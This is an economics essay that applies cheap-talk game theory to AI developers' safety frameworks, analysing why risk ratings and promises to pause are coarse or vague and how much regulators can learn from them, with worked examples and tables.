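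We can measure how much the regulator learns by how far the message reduces its average squared error. With no information, the regulator chooses 0.5 and the error is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a message, t falls in a range of length L with probability L, and the error within that range is L²/12, so the overall error is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. For lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 this is about 0.031, so the message removes 63 percent of the variance.

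| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Lengths | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.24, the developer can still send two messages, but the lower range has shrunk to the bottom 2 percent of the scale. The developer can credibly convey only whether its model falls in that range, which removes about 6 percent of the variance. At 0.25, the lower range disappears and the developer can convey nothing.

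On average, the developer gains no extra freedom from its bias, because the regulator allows for the exaggeration. With two ranges and a bias of b = 0.1, the regulator's average action is 0.5, the same as the average true value. The developer's average loss is the remaining variance plus b², or about 0.041. If it could report the exact truth and be believed, its loss would be b², or 0.01. Before it learns how safe its model is, the developer would therefore be better off if something forced it to be honest.

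### More conflict, fewer and less equal categories

The game predicts that as the conflict of interest grows, a biased sender can communicate using fewer ranges, and that those ranges become less equal in size. The maximum number falls slowly at first. Quadrupling a bias of 0.01 reduces it only from seven to four. The developer has two messages available at a bias of either 0.1 or 0.2, but the less equal ranges at 0.2 leave the regulator with almost twice as much remaining variance.

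The other prediction is that the categories are widest at the end toward which the sender exaggerates. If a developer wants to seem safer than it is, its categories have to be broader for safe models than for dangerous ones. Every developer is tempted to claim that its model is very safe, so the regulator can't trust fine distinctions among such claims. Few developers would falsely admit that their model is among the most dangerous, so the regulator can trust finer distinctions among those admissions.

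OpenAI's ratings have roughly this shape, with one category for everything from a harmless model to one just short of High and two for the dangerous end of the scale. But the ratings would probably look much the same if OpenAI and its readers had identical interests, because nobody needs to distinguish a harmless model from a nearly harmless one if neither calls for special safeguards. OpenAI dropped its lower levels for much this reason. The Critical category may also be wide, since it has no upper limit, and there is no common scale for comparing the categories' widths.

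OpenAI's three ratings are not a reliable guide to its bias either. In the game, three ratings are the maximum for a bias between 1/24 and 1/12, but this result assumes that the regulator can adjust its action by any amount and so always benefits from finer information. If real regulators could only allow, restrict or forbid a release, three categories might be all they needed, and even an unbiased developer would have little reason to provide more. A better test would compare several developers, or one developer before and after its commercial pressures changed, to see whether reports were coarser when the conflict of interest was greater. This test would still require a separate measure of the conflict.

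### Which equilibrium to expect

The formulas give the largest possible number of categories, but there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number. With a bias of 0.05, the developer and the regulator could use three ranges, two ranges with lengths of 0.4 and 0.6, or a single range. The single-range case is called babbling, and in it the regulator always chooses 0.5. The theory therefore sets an upper limit on how much a developer can convey but does not guarantee that the developer conveys anything.

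Economists usually assume that the two sides will reach the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel originally argued that both sides prefer it, on average, before the sender learns the truth. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) describes this argument as no longer compelling, because a sender that already knows the truth may prefer a less informative outcome. With a bias of 0.1, for example, a developer at 0.4 wants an action of exactly 0.5, which is what babbling gives it.

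The standard tests for implausible equilibria don't help either. They depend on what the receiver would believe after an unexpected message, but because messages don't directly affect payoffs, every message can already be in use, which leaves none unexpected. Joseph Farrell's test is too strict, because it rejects every equilibrium when this version of the game has more than one.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which they call "no incentive to separate." An equilibrium passes if the developer with the least safe model would not gain by proving how unsafe the model is. With a bias of 0.1, this developer wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5 and misses its ideal by 0.4, but if it revealed the truth it would get 0 and miss by only 0.1, so babbling fails the test. With two ranges it gets 0.15 and misses by 0.05, so it would not gain by revealing the truth. In the uniform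 version of the game, only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes, because the first range must be no longer than 4b, where b is the bias, and a longer one would leave room for another range below it.

This test relies on the regulator believing a developer that confesses to having the most dangerous model. That is plausible if developers generally want to appear safer than they are, since few would confess falsely. Chen and colleagues also reach the same result without directly assuming that the confession is believed. They add either a small chance that the sender is honest and a small chance that the receiver is credulous, or a small penalty for lying. If safer developers also never send lower messages than less safe ones, all the equilibria that remain as these chances or the penalty shrink to zero pass the test.

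Investors and some customers may be impressed by a model powerful enough to be dangerous, so a developer that wanted to impress them would also have a reason to overstate the danger. An admission that a model is dangerous would therefore be much less convincing to them.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) supports the most informative equilibrium with an argument about learning. It assumes that both sides respect a shared order of messages, so that "very safe" never signals less safety than "fairly safe." If each side repeatedly adjusts to what the other did last, and enough messages are available, they reach the equilibrium with the most ranges wherever they began. The boundary in the earlier example moved from 0.5 to 0.3 through this process.

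Other ways of learning may never reach a stable outcome. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the sender with a simple algorithm that tries out messages and comes to favor those that have worked well for it. When its interests differed from the receiver's, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria was stable. In simulations, the algorithm usually grouped together all true values above some point and reported those below it almost exactly, while constantly inflating its messages. The receiver adjusted to the inflation as it happened, and both did better than in the best equilibrium.

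Calvano and colleagues assumed that the receiver always knows the algorithm's current strategy, whereas regulators rarely know how a developer decides what to write. Still, the result shows that the coarse ranges limit what a sender can convey once both sides have settled into stable habits. Safety frameworks are new and companies revise them often, so developers and regulators may not have reached that point.

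Researchers are also still looking for a general argument for selecting the most informative equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a criterion that picks the more appealing equilibrium in several simple games, but it cannot single out the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's game. It is reasonable to assume that developers and their readers communicate as well as their interests allow, but if readers have stopped paying attention, the actual outcome could be babbling.

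### Changing the assumptions

Communication can be coarse even when the two sides agree on the ideal action. In Dilmé (2018), *Skewed Information Transmission*, both sides want the action to match the truth, but they differ over which mistakes are worse. Suppose the regulator thinks too much freedom is as bad as too little, while the developer thinks it is only half as bad. Each range in a partition equilibrium is then twice as long as the one below it. With three ranges the lengths are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the top range always covers at least half the scale, however many ranges there are.

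In this version of the game, the two sides have the same ideal, so a developer that knows the truth perfectly can report it exactly. But Dilmé shows that any error in the developer's observation, however small, makes every equilibrium substantially coarse. This may describe AI developers better than a fixed bias does. Most would agree with regulators that a dangerous model needs strong safeguards, but they may worry more than regulators do about needless restrictions, and their tests are imperfect.

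Verifiable evidence can make communication more precise. Suppose a developer could prove, at no cost, that its model was at least as safe as it claimed. The developer with the safest model would do so, because otherwise the regulator would treat that model as average for the top range. The developer with the next safest model would then have to do the same or be grouped with less safe ones, and so on down the scale. As Chen and colleagues explain, every developer would end up revealing the truth, and the regulator would assume the worst of any that stayed silent. Tests of AI models are rarely so conclusive, and developers run many of them privately, but some of this pressure could arise if outside evaluators had enough access.

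Repeated dealings may also allow more exact communication. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a sender and receiver who interact repeatedly and care a great deal about the future. In its efficient outcomes, the receiver chooses t plus at most half the bias. A regulator might accept slightly looser limits than it wanted in return for honest reports, as long as the developer would lose more from ending the arrangement than it could gain from one exaggeration.

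A published framework also has many readers, while the basic game has one. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses who have preferences of their own. The number of ranges is limited in the same way, but by an "effective bias" that accounts for the witnesses. The number of categories a developer can use with a regulator may therefore depend on who else reads the framework.

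### Information and wording

The game determines how much information reaches the receiver, but not the words used to convey it. With a bias of 0.1, developers below 0.3 might write "our model needs strong safeguards" and those above might write "our model is safe." The first group could equally well write "0.90" and the second "0.97." A regulator that understood this custom would respond with 0.15 to the first number and 0.65 to the second, as it would to the two phrases. Although the numbers look precise, the regulator learns from them only whether the true value is below or above 0.3.

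The theory doesn't determine which words carry which meanings, which Gordon and colleagues call "message indeterminacy." A white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw, and either word works as long as speakers and listeners in that city apply it to the same houses. When Gordon and colleagues add the shared order of messages and rule out strategies that are never worth using, they find that an upwardly biased sender uses only the highest messages available. The theory is therefore as consistent with inflated, exact-sounding claims that everyone discounts as it is with broad phrases.

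The game also doesn't explain why a developer would write "significant" when it could give a cutoff, since coarse categories can have sharp boundaries. Readers may also learn very little from an exact figure. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions is far more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize," but if readers conclude from either one only that the company has some safeguards, they have learned the same thing from both.

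A sender can also communicate precisely, at least when it is not very strategic. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in this game. They told the models the true value, their bias and the payoffs, and the models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver could recover the true value by subtracting the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. At a bias of 0.12, where the best equilibrium has only two ranges, the models' messages carried about four and a half times as much information as that equilibrium allows.

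This was not an equilibrium, because a model facing a receiver who subtracted the bias could have done better by exaggerating more. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, those built for extended reasoning stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and conditions. They could communicate in ranges but did not do so unprompted. However, each message was a one-time task, so the models could not learn from a regulator's reactions. A company that deals with regulators for years can, and has a commercial reason to do so.

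Finding out whether a developer's claims are coarse in Crawford and Sobel's sense therefore requires looking at how the claims vary with the facts and how readers respond to them. Suppose one developer gives models of very different safety the same score, 0.97, while another gives each model a different score that readers can correct for bias. Only the first developer is communicating coarsely, although both developers' published claims look equally precise.

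## What a coarse promise reveals about future conduct

A promise to pause, unlike a safety rating of an existing model, concerns something the developer has not yet done and may not want to do when the time comes. Cheap-talk theory can still apply if we treat the promise as a report of the developer's preferences. On this reading, a developer that says "We will pause" is claiming high resolve, and it would usually like outsiders to overestimate its resolve.

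Central banks also announce intentions that they remain free to change at their next meeting. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve said interest rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013," and at other times it has said only that policy would be "data dependent," according to Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026).

### Stein's central bank

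In *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, Stein (1989) argued that the Fed cannot credibly announce precise goals, because it would like to manipulate people's expectations. It can, however, credibly announce a range that contains a goal.

Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* models a Fed that has the same secret target, T, for the exchange rate in each of two periods. It also wants to keep the interest rate at a normal level, which everyone knows. Its only tool is the money supply in the second period. More money raises the exchange rate but lowers the interest rate, so the Fed compromises and plans a money supply of T/2.

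The exchange rate in the first period depends on what people expect the Fed to do in the second. To bring that rate to its target, T, immediately, the Fed needs people to expect a money supply of T, twice what it plans to supply. People know that the Fed always supplies half its target, so the Fed wants them to believe that its target is 2T, double the true one.

Exact announcements unravel here as they do in Crawford and Sobel's game, but ranges can be credible. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 35. (Stein's model also allows negative targets, which mirror the positive ones.) The Fed can credibly say that its target is between 0 and 1, between 1 and 6, or between 6 and 35, and people will assume the midpoint: 0.5, 3.5 or 20.5. If the target is 5, the Fed would like people to believe 10. The true range leads them to 3.5, which is 6.5 too low, but the range above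 would lead them to 20.5, which is 10.5 too high, so the Fed tells the truth. If the target is exactly 6, the Fed wants people to believe 12 and misses by 8.5 either way. The boundaries follow the rule

next boundary = 6 × this boundary − previous boundary

The ranges widen quickly because the Fed wants to exaggerate more as its target grows. Stein writes that a Fed that wants to lie "has to tell big lies, rather than small ones."

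Conlon objects that nothing obliges the Fed to choose from this list. With a target of 5, it could announce "between 8 and 12," and if people again assumed the midpoint, they would believe exactly what it wanted. The ranges are credible only if the public treats many similar announcements alike and then changes its mind abruptly when the wording changes past some point. Conlon finds such jumps implausible. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich 1995) describes one way they could happen. People who hear an unfamiliar range may conclude that something has gone badly wrong, and the Fed may not want to risk that.

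Jumps are more plausible when the speaker uses a few established labels. OpenAI can call a model High or Critical, but its framework has no category for "nearly Critical." A company can adjust a written promise more gradually, from "will" to "expect to" to "would strongly consider." Stein's theory therefore fits the labels in safety frameworks better than the promises.

Some models of monetary policy give cheap talk less value than this. *When and how much to talk* finds that imprecise announcements are meaningful only if something can constrain the central bank's later actions, and that the loss of flexibility can be very harmful.

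### A developer's promise as a claim about its resolve

Suppose a developer's resolve, r, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator chooses a, how much to rely on the developer's promise instead of imposing its own rules, and wants a to equal r. The developer wants a to equal r + b, which is somewhat more trust than it deserves. As before, the developer keeps a safeguard if r is at least the burden c.

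This is Crawford and Sobel's game with resolve in place of safety, so the boundary between two credible messages is at 1/2 − 2b. If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Developers whose resolve is above 0.3 make a strong promise, such as "we will pause until the safeguards are ready," and the rest make a weak one, such as "we would consider pausing."

Suppose the burden is 0.5. Outsiders who had heard no promise would put the chance that the developer keeps its safeguard at 50 percent. They can infer from a strong promise that the developer's resolve is between 0.3 and 1, which raises the chance to 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. A weak promise lowers it to zero. If b is 0.2, the boundary between weak and strong promises falls to 0.1, and a strong promise raises the chance only to 56 percent. If b is 0.25, all developers say the same thing and outsiders learn nothing.

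The table shows the chance that a developer keeps its safeguard after making the strongest promise available. With a bias of 0.05, the developer can choose from three promises instead of two.

| Bias b | Burden of 0.2 | Burden of 0.5 | Burden of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 56% | 22% |
| 0.25 or more (nothing learned) | 80% | 50% | 20% |

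Even the strongest promise is weak evidence of what a developer would do under severe pressure. With a bias of 0.1, it raises the estimated chance that the developer would withstand a burden of 0.8 from 20 percent to only 29 percent, because moderately determined companies make the same promise as extremely determined ones. A weak promise is rarer and more informative. Outsiders can take a statement such as Anthropic's "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" almost at face value, as they can an admission that a model is dangerous, unless the company had another motive for caution, such as legal advice.

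No published model appears to treat safety frameworks as cheap talk, so applying the theory to developers is an inference. The closest model is in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which adapts games about a country's resolve to fight. One state knows whether it would violate another's sovereignty if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage, and it tries to signal that it would not. However, the paper studies costly signals, such as tying one's hands or spending money that can't be recovered, rather than cheap talk. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a related problem in which the sender is an AI agent and a user decides whether to delegate work to it.

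### Does a developer know its own resolve?

A company may not know what it would sacrifice until it has to choose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, gives a possible example. People generally understood the older policy to mean that Anthropic would protect its model weights against state-backed attackers once its models became capable enough. As that point approached, the employee saw no plausible way to have this protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it about as severely. The employee thought slowing down this much would be a bad idea for Anthropic unless other developers did the same, and came to see binding commitments as "harder to get right than I'd thought."

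However, the employee also writes that a unilateral pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that METR's original proposal included an exception for when competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic may have discovered that it had less resolve than it had believed, or some of the people involved may have always expected its resolve to be low in this situation. Outsiders could not have told which from the text of the old policy.

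A promise is less informative when a developer has imperfect knowledge of its own resolve, partly because the impression behind the promise may be wrong. Suppose that impression is exactly right half the time and meaningless the other half, and the developer can't tell which. Its best estimate is then halfway between the impression and the average of 0.5, so its estimates range only from 0.25 to 0.75. A bias of 0.1 is twice as large relative to this narrower range, so more developers make the strong promise, which also makes it less informative. As a result, the chance that a developer who made a strong promise withstands a burden of 0.5 falls from 71 to 53 percent. For a developer who made a weak promise, the chance rises from zero to 25 percent.

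*Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) models a central bank that takes its own uncertainty into account. The bank is deliberately imprecise, and it becomes more precise as it grows more confident in its forecasts. A developer unsure of its resolve might likewise avoid a firm promise without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Why too much trust might be unwelcome

The figures above apply to a developer that wants only a little more trust than it deserves. If a developer instead wanted as much trust as it could get, whatever its resolve, a strong promise, like the job applicant's "I work hard," would reveal nothing about that resolve.

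The Fed in Stein's model avoids this problem because, in a line that Haubrich quotes, "not all types want to create the same expectations." A Fed with a target of 1 wants people to believe its target is 2, and would be worse off if they believed it was 20. Haubrich compares this to classified ads, where the owner of a comic book collection could advertise a piano but would attract the wrong buyers.

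To find the equivalent for a developer, suppose that complete trust is worth V more to it than no trust, and that the value rises steadily in between. Suppose also that a mismatch between outsiders' trust and the developer's resolve reduces its payoff by H times the square of the gap, so that H is the loss when outsiders trust it completely and it has no resolve.

developer's payoff = Va − H(a − r)²

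This payoff is highest when a equals r + V/(2H), so the developer's bias is V/(2H). The developer can convey information only if this bias is below 1/4, so H, the harm from completely misplaced trust, must be more than twice V, the full commercial and political value of outsiders' trust. For a bias of 0.1, H must be five times V.

Excess trust may harm a company by making its policy harder to change when people take it too strictly. The Anthropic employee was frustrated that many readers thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and saw any loosening as "inherently dishonorable." The employee would have pushed for a much less ambitious first policy if they had thought of future revisions that way. This is direct evidence that a developer can find excess trust unwelcome, but the employee complained more than two years after the first policy, when Anthropic had already received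 whatever benefits the trust had brought. The employee also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. A company that benefits from excess trust at first and regrets it later will still have a large bias when it writes its promise.

Regulators might also turn a voluntary promise into law. The employee hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' policies as a "floor" for regulation. A developer might then be held to a burden it had only claimed to be willing to bear. This possibility gives a company reason not to overstate its commitment only if it expects strict regulation, which the employee did not think likely.

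Employees read the framework too, and misunderstanding it can harm the company right away. Under the older policy, some people thought Anthropic was trying to protect its model weights even from sophisticated technical staff with authorized access to them, while others thought the standard was lower. If staff take a requirement more seriously than management intended, they may neglect more useful work. Because employees and regulators read the same text, this harm could limit how far a developer exaggerates to outsiders.

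A developer may also want a record of keeping its word. *Persuasion for the long run* models a sender who faces a series of receivers, each of whom sees some record of the sender's past accuracy. The sender's only reason to be honest is to protect that record. This incentive can keep the sender honest, but if all feedback is public, it often requires occasional wasteful punishments, even when everyone can monitor the sender's accuracy perfectly. A record of coarse summary statistics can avoid that waste.

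Such a record is hard to build when a promise rarely comes due. A promise to publish a report with every new model might come due several times a year, while a promise to pause might not come due for years. In *The Confidence Game*, the user learns how well the AI agent performs only by delegating to it. Similarly, a regulator that distrusts a developer and imposes its own rules never learns whether the developer would have kept its promise voluntarily. The bias could therefore be small for routine promises but too large for any communication about a pause, because the developer benefits from being trusted long before it has to pause, if it ever does.

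Outsiders also have to know roughly how large the bias is. Suppose half of all developers have a bias of 0.1, the rest want as much trust as possible, and nobody can tell them apart. The second group always makes the strong promise, so a strong promise raises the chance of withstanding a burden of 0.5 to only 57 percent.

Uncertainty about bias doesn't always do this much damage. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) cites work by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken implying that communication can be better when an expert might be biased or unbiased than when everyone knows the expert has an intermediate bias. The bias may also result from earlier choices, as in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest* (Antić and Persico, 2020), where senders' and receivers' decisions determine how far their interests diverge. A developer would increase its bias by raising money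 from investors who want fast releases, and might reduce it by giving an independent body power over safety decisions.

### Ranking protections by risk area

Even a developer that wants unlimited trust can reveal something if outsiders care about more than one safeguard. Suppose it has separate protections against biological misuse and cyberattacks, and its resolve to keep each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Outsiders learn nothing when the developer praises either protection, because it would do so whatever its resolve, but it can credibly say which one it would keep longer.

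If a developer says it ranks its biological protections above its cyber protections, outsiders estimate its resolve at 2/3 for the biological protections and 1/3 for the cyber ones. These are the averages of the larger and smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1. If it ranks the cyber protections first, the estimates are reversed. The two estimates add up to 1 either way, so a developer that values trust equally in both areas gains nothing by lying. The chance that the developer withstands a burden of 0.5 rises from 50 to 75 percent for the protection it ranks first and falls to 25 percent for the other. With three protections, the chance for the top one is 88 percent.

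In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) showed that rankings like this can be credible in many situations. For example, an employer may have no reason to believe a professor who praises a single student, but can learn something when the professor ranks several. As the number of issues grows, a complete ranking comes close to revealing everything the expert knows.

A simple ranking can fail if the issues differ too much in importance to the developer. If the developer valued trust in its biological protections four times as much as trust in its cyber protections, it would always rank biology first. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* proves that some comparison is still credible, as long as outsiders know what the developer wants and its wishes don't depend on the truth. With these weights, one credible comparison leads outsiders to estimate either 0.56 for biology and 0.26 for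 cyber, or 0.44 and 0.74. The developer has to give up 0.48 on cyber to gain 0.12 on biology. Outsiders therefore learn less about biology, where the developer most wants their trust, than about cyber.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) explain in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a sender like this becomes credible by "degrading self-serving information." In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. Whichever one is good, the think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and no reform at 0. The lawmaker thinks the two are equally likely to be good and will adopt a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one.

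If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. Suppose instead that it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and one-third of the time when it isn't. After hearing "second," the lawmaker is exactly 75 percent sure that the second reform is good, and adopts it half the time. A recommendation of the first reform is always correct, so the lawmaker always follows it. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to change this pattern. A developer that particularly wanted trust on biology could likewise rank biology first and keep some credibility, but only if outsiders gave that ranking less weight than the opposite one.

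Anthropic's policy contains something like a ranking, since the company is more confident of meeting its recommended standards for known weapons and sabotage than for automated research. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" applies to High models in every area, so readers can't tell from it which safeguards the company would give up first. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's earlier paper makes a similar point about stock analysts, whose "buy" ratings can be credible because the same analysts rate other stocks "sell." Anthropic's differences in wording may reflect how hard each safeguard is to build more than how determined the company is, but either would help outsiders judge which promises it is most likely to keep.

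A developer would want to publish such a ranking if one excellent protection could win outsiders over. In an example Wolitzky uses, a seller with two products raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by saying which is better, because the buyer needs only one. Regulators are more likely to worry about the weakest protection. They would estimate the developer's resolve at 1/2 for both protections without a ranking, but at 1/3 for the weaker one with a ranking, so the developer would prefer not to publish one. Wolitzky doubts that we should expect informative communication in such cases, although the standard tests don't rule it out. A public ranking could also show attackers where to concentrate their efforts.

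Wolitzky raises a further doubt about these comparisons. They are credible because the sender is indifferent between the possible messages, so even a slight preference for one message could determine what it says. If executives found it a little more convenient to praise their biological protections, they might do so regardless of their resolve. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows that some communication is still possible when there is a small chance that the sender's preferences differ from what people expect, but economists have not settled how robust these comparisons are in general.

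### Resolve that changes after the promise

The game assumes that resolve stays the same between the promise and the test. Haubrich points out that a regulator's preferences may change with new administrations and appointments. A developer's resolve may likewise change with a new chief executive, new investors or a stronger competitor. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that such a change replaces the developer's resolve with a new value, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a developer that makes a strong promise has a 71 percent chance of withstanding a burden of 0.5 at the time, that chance falls to 61 percent after three years and 57 percent after five.

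A promise can also change the resolve of the company that makes it. The Anthropic employee believes that the policy made the company's models harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. The work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a clear public goal helped to get it. One original purpose of such policies was to create this kind of internal pressure. If it works, outsiders should trust a promise more than they would under a model that treats resolve as fixed.

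But a demanding promise can also affect how a company judges its own models. The employee felt that the older policy's requirements for more capable models had put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessments. A company that doesn't want to pause can break its promise or conclude that its model has not quite reached the threshold. Outsiders would see no broken promise in the second case, even though the company's resolve had failed.

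## Why coarse statements need not be vague

Crawford and Sobel's game can explain why a biased developer uses only a few categories, but not why the categories have vague boundaries. Anthropic could have put a percentage in its "significantly help" threshold and kept the category just as wide.

### Lipman's puzzle

In *Why is Language Vague?*, Lipman (2025) asks why people call someone "tall" when they could agree that the word means above six foot two. The paper, whose full abstract is "I don't know," dates from 1999.

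In Lipman's main example, one person has to describe a Mr. X to another, who will collect him at the airport. The listener can rank the travelers by height but can't measure them, and may approach only one. Both people want the listener to find Mr. X, and they have only two words. Lipman shows that the best language uses "tall" for everybody above the median height and "short" for everybody below it. The listener then approaches the tallest traveler after hearing "tall" and the shortest after hearing "short." If there are two other travelers, the listener finds Mr. X 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random guess.

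Now suppose the speaker uses the same words vaguely. Heights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance of saying "tall" equals Mr. X's height, so the speaker calls a man at 0.7 "tall" 70 percent of the time. The listener should still approach the tallest or the shortest traveler, but the success rate falls to 50 percent.

A speaker who drew a new cutoff at random on each occasion, and said "tall" whenever Mr. X was above it, would talk in exactly this way. For any fixed cutoff c,

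success rate = 1/3 + c(1 − c)

which is 58 percent when c is 0.5, 52 percent when it is 0.25 or 0.75, and 33 percent when it is 0 or 1. The vague speaker gets the average of all these rates, and an average can't be higher than the best number in it.

Lipman's theorem extends this argument to any situation in which the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A vague language is a mixture of precise ones, so its value to both people is an average of the values of those precise languages. At least one of the precise languages must therefore do at least as well as the vague one, no matter how few words the language has.

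Several obvious defenses of vague words fail against this argument. People who can't measure height exactly could still define "tall" by a sharp cutoff in their imperfect measurements. A developer could likewise define "significantly help" by the result of a particular trial, even a flawed one. A precise language could also have separate cutoffs for newborns and basketball players, since "tall" means something different for each. Exact cutoffs may be hard to learn by listening to other people talk, but Lipman replies that anyone could look up "tall" in a dictionary and use a tape measure. A safety framework can also contain its own definitions.

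Lipman faults the models rather than people's use of vague words. Speaking would plainly be harder without such words, so the models must leave out whatever makes them useful.

Lipman assumes common interests because a wish to hide information does not seem to be the main reason ordinary language is vague. That wish could well be a reason safety frameworks are vague. But even in Crawford and Sobel's game, where interests differ, only a developer exactly at a boundary is indifferent between two messages, so almost no developer has a reason to alternate between them. Explaining vagueness therefore requires changing something about the game besides the players' interests.

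### Misunderstandings that help both sides

The economist Roger Myerson devised a game in which two people communicate better by carrier pigeon if the pigeon sometimes fails to arrive. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs, which fit a developer and a regulator fairly well. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and only the developer knows which. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

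| Model | Free release | Restricted release | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Dangerous | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

A developer with a dangerous model wants restrictions, perhaps because it fears an accident, but it prefers a free release to a ban. If every message got through, the regulator would allow a free release after the message "our model is safe" and impose a ban after silence. The developer of a dangerous model would then claim that it was safe, to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The regulator would have to ignore the claim and restrict every model, which gives the regulator 2 and the developer 1 on average.

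Now suppose the message gets through only half the time. Silence may mean that the model is dangerous, or that the model is safe and its developer's message was lost. A silent developer's model has a one in three chance of being safe, which makes restrictions and a ban equally good for the regulator. If slightly fewer messages got through, restrictions would be better. If the regulator responds to silence with restrictions, the developer of a dangerous model gets 2 by staying silent and only 1.5 on average by lying, so it stays silent. The developer's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the regulator's from 2 to 2.25.

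In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found a similar effect in Crawford and Sobel's game. With a bias of 0.1 and reliable messages, the developer can use two ranges, which meet at 0.3. Suppose instead that one message in 126 is garbled, and that the parties use their messages so that a garbled one always seems to come from the lowest range. Three ranges are then possible, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32.

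The extra range is possible because the regulator becomes more lenient toward developers that admit to having a very dangerous model. One in six of the admissions it receives is a garbled message, so it chooses 0.10 instead of the 0.02 it would choose if it were sure. This gives the developer of the most dangerous model exactly the freedom it wants, so that developer has no reason to exaggerate.

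The noise reduces the regulator's average squared error only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and Blume and colleagues show that no other amount would do better at this bias. Noise matters more when the conflict is severe. At biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where reliable messages can convey nothing, adding any amount of noise short of total lets the two sides communicate. If their interests coincide, noise only does harm, as we would expect from Lipman's theorem.

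A word such as "significantly" could add noise. Suppose a company announces that its model does not significantly help weapon makers, and some regulators read this as a firm finding while others dismiss it as standard wording. A company that does not make this claim then looks less guilty than it would if every regulator took the wording seriously, so it has less reason to make the claim falsely. This may explain why both sides accept the word, but the developer in these cheap-talk models does not choose the noise.

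De Jaegher and van Rooij object in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts* that noisy messages are very difficult to connect with natural language. The noise helps only if the speaker visibly can't control how the listener will interpret the words. A developer has a good deal of control if it can explain to the regulator what it meant by "significantly".

Noise also does not explain a discretionary clause such as Anthropic's "would strongly consider pausing." Readers understand that the clause leaves the company free not to pause. They are unsure what the company will do, and they would not learn this from a clearer reading of the sentence.

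### Choosing the less precise message

People do read the same words differently. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) describes an experiment in which thirteen people counted the red squares and the blue squares on part of a color chart, and no two gave the same numbers. In another, people disagreed widely about what it means to "know" the programming language Java. Some thought having heard of it was enough, while others expected the ability to write complex programs. Readers of a safety framework could disagree as widely about who has a basic technical background.

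Blume and Board take this imperfection of language as given and ask whether a speaker would add to it on purpose. In their main model, the truth is either 0 or 1, which can stand for a dangerous or a safe AI model. The developer chooses a message anywhere from 0 to 1, but the regulator perceives it with a random error. The regulator then grants an amount of freedom equal to the probability it assigns to the AI model being safe.

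Suppose that the regulator initially puts this probability at 75 percent, that the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the developer's bias is 0.5. A developer with a safe model sends 1, the highest possible message. A developer with a dangerous model wants a freedom of 0.5. Sending 0, the message the regulator would be least likely to confuse with 1, would usually get it less than that. If it sent 1, the regulator would learn nothing and grant 0.75, which is more than it wants. In equilibrium it sends 0.26. The regulator's reading then has a 23 percent chance of falling nearer to the safe developer's message than to the dangerous developer's, compared with 16 percent if the dangerous developer had sent 0.

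When the bias is small enough, the developer of a dangerous model sends 0 and adds no vagueness. Above that level, its message moves closer to 1 as the bias grows, at least in equilibria that the two sides would return to after a small disturbance. Blume and Board could not fully extend this result to more than two levels of safety, because each developer's message then depends on how the others adjust theirs. But they found that every developer sending a message between the extremes still exaggerates.

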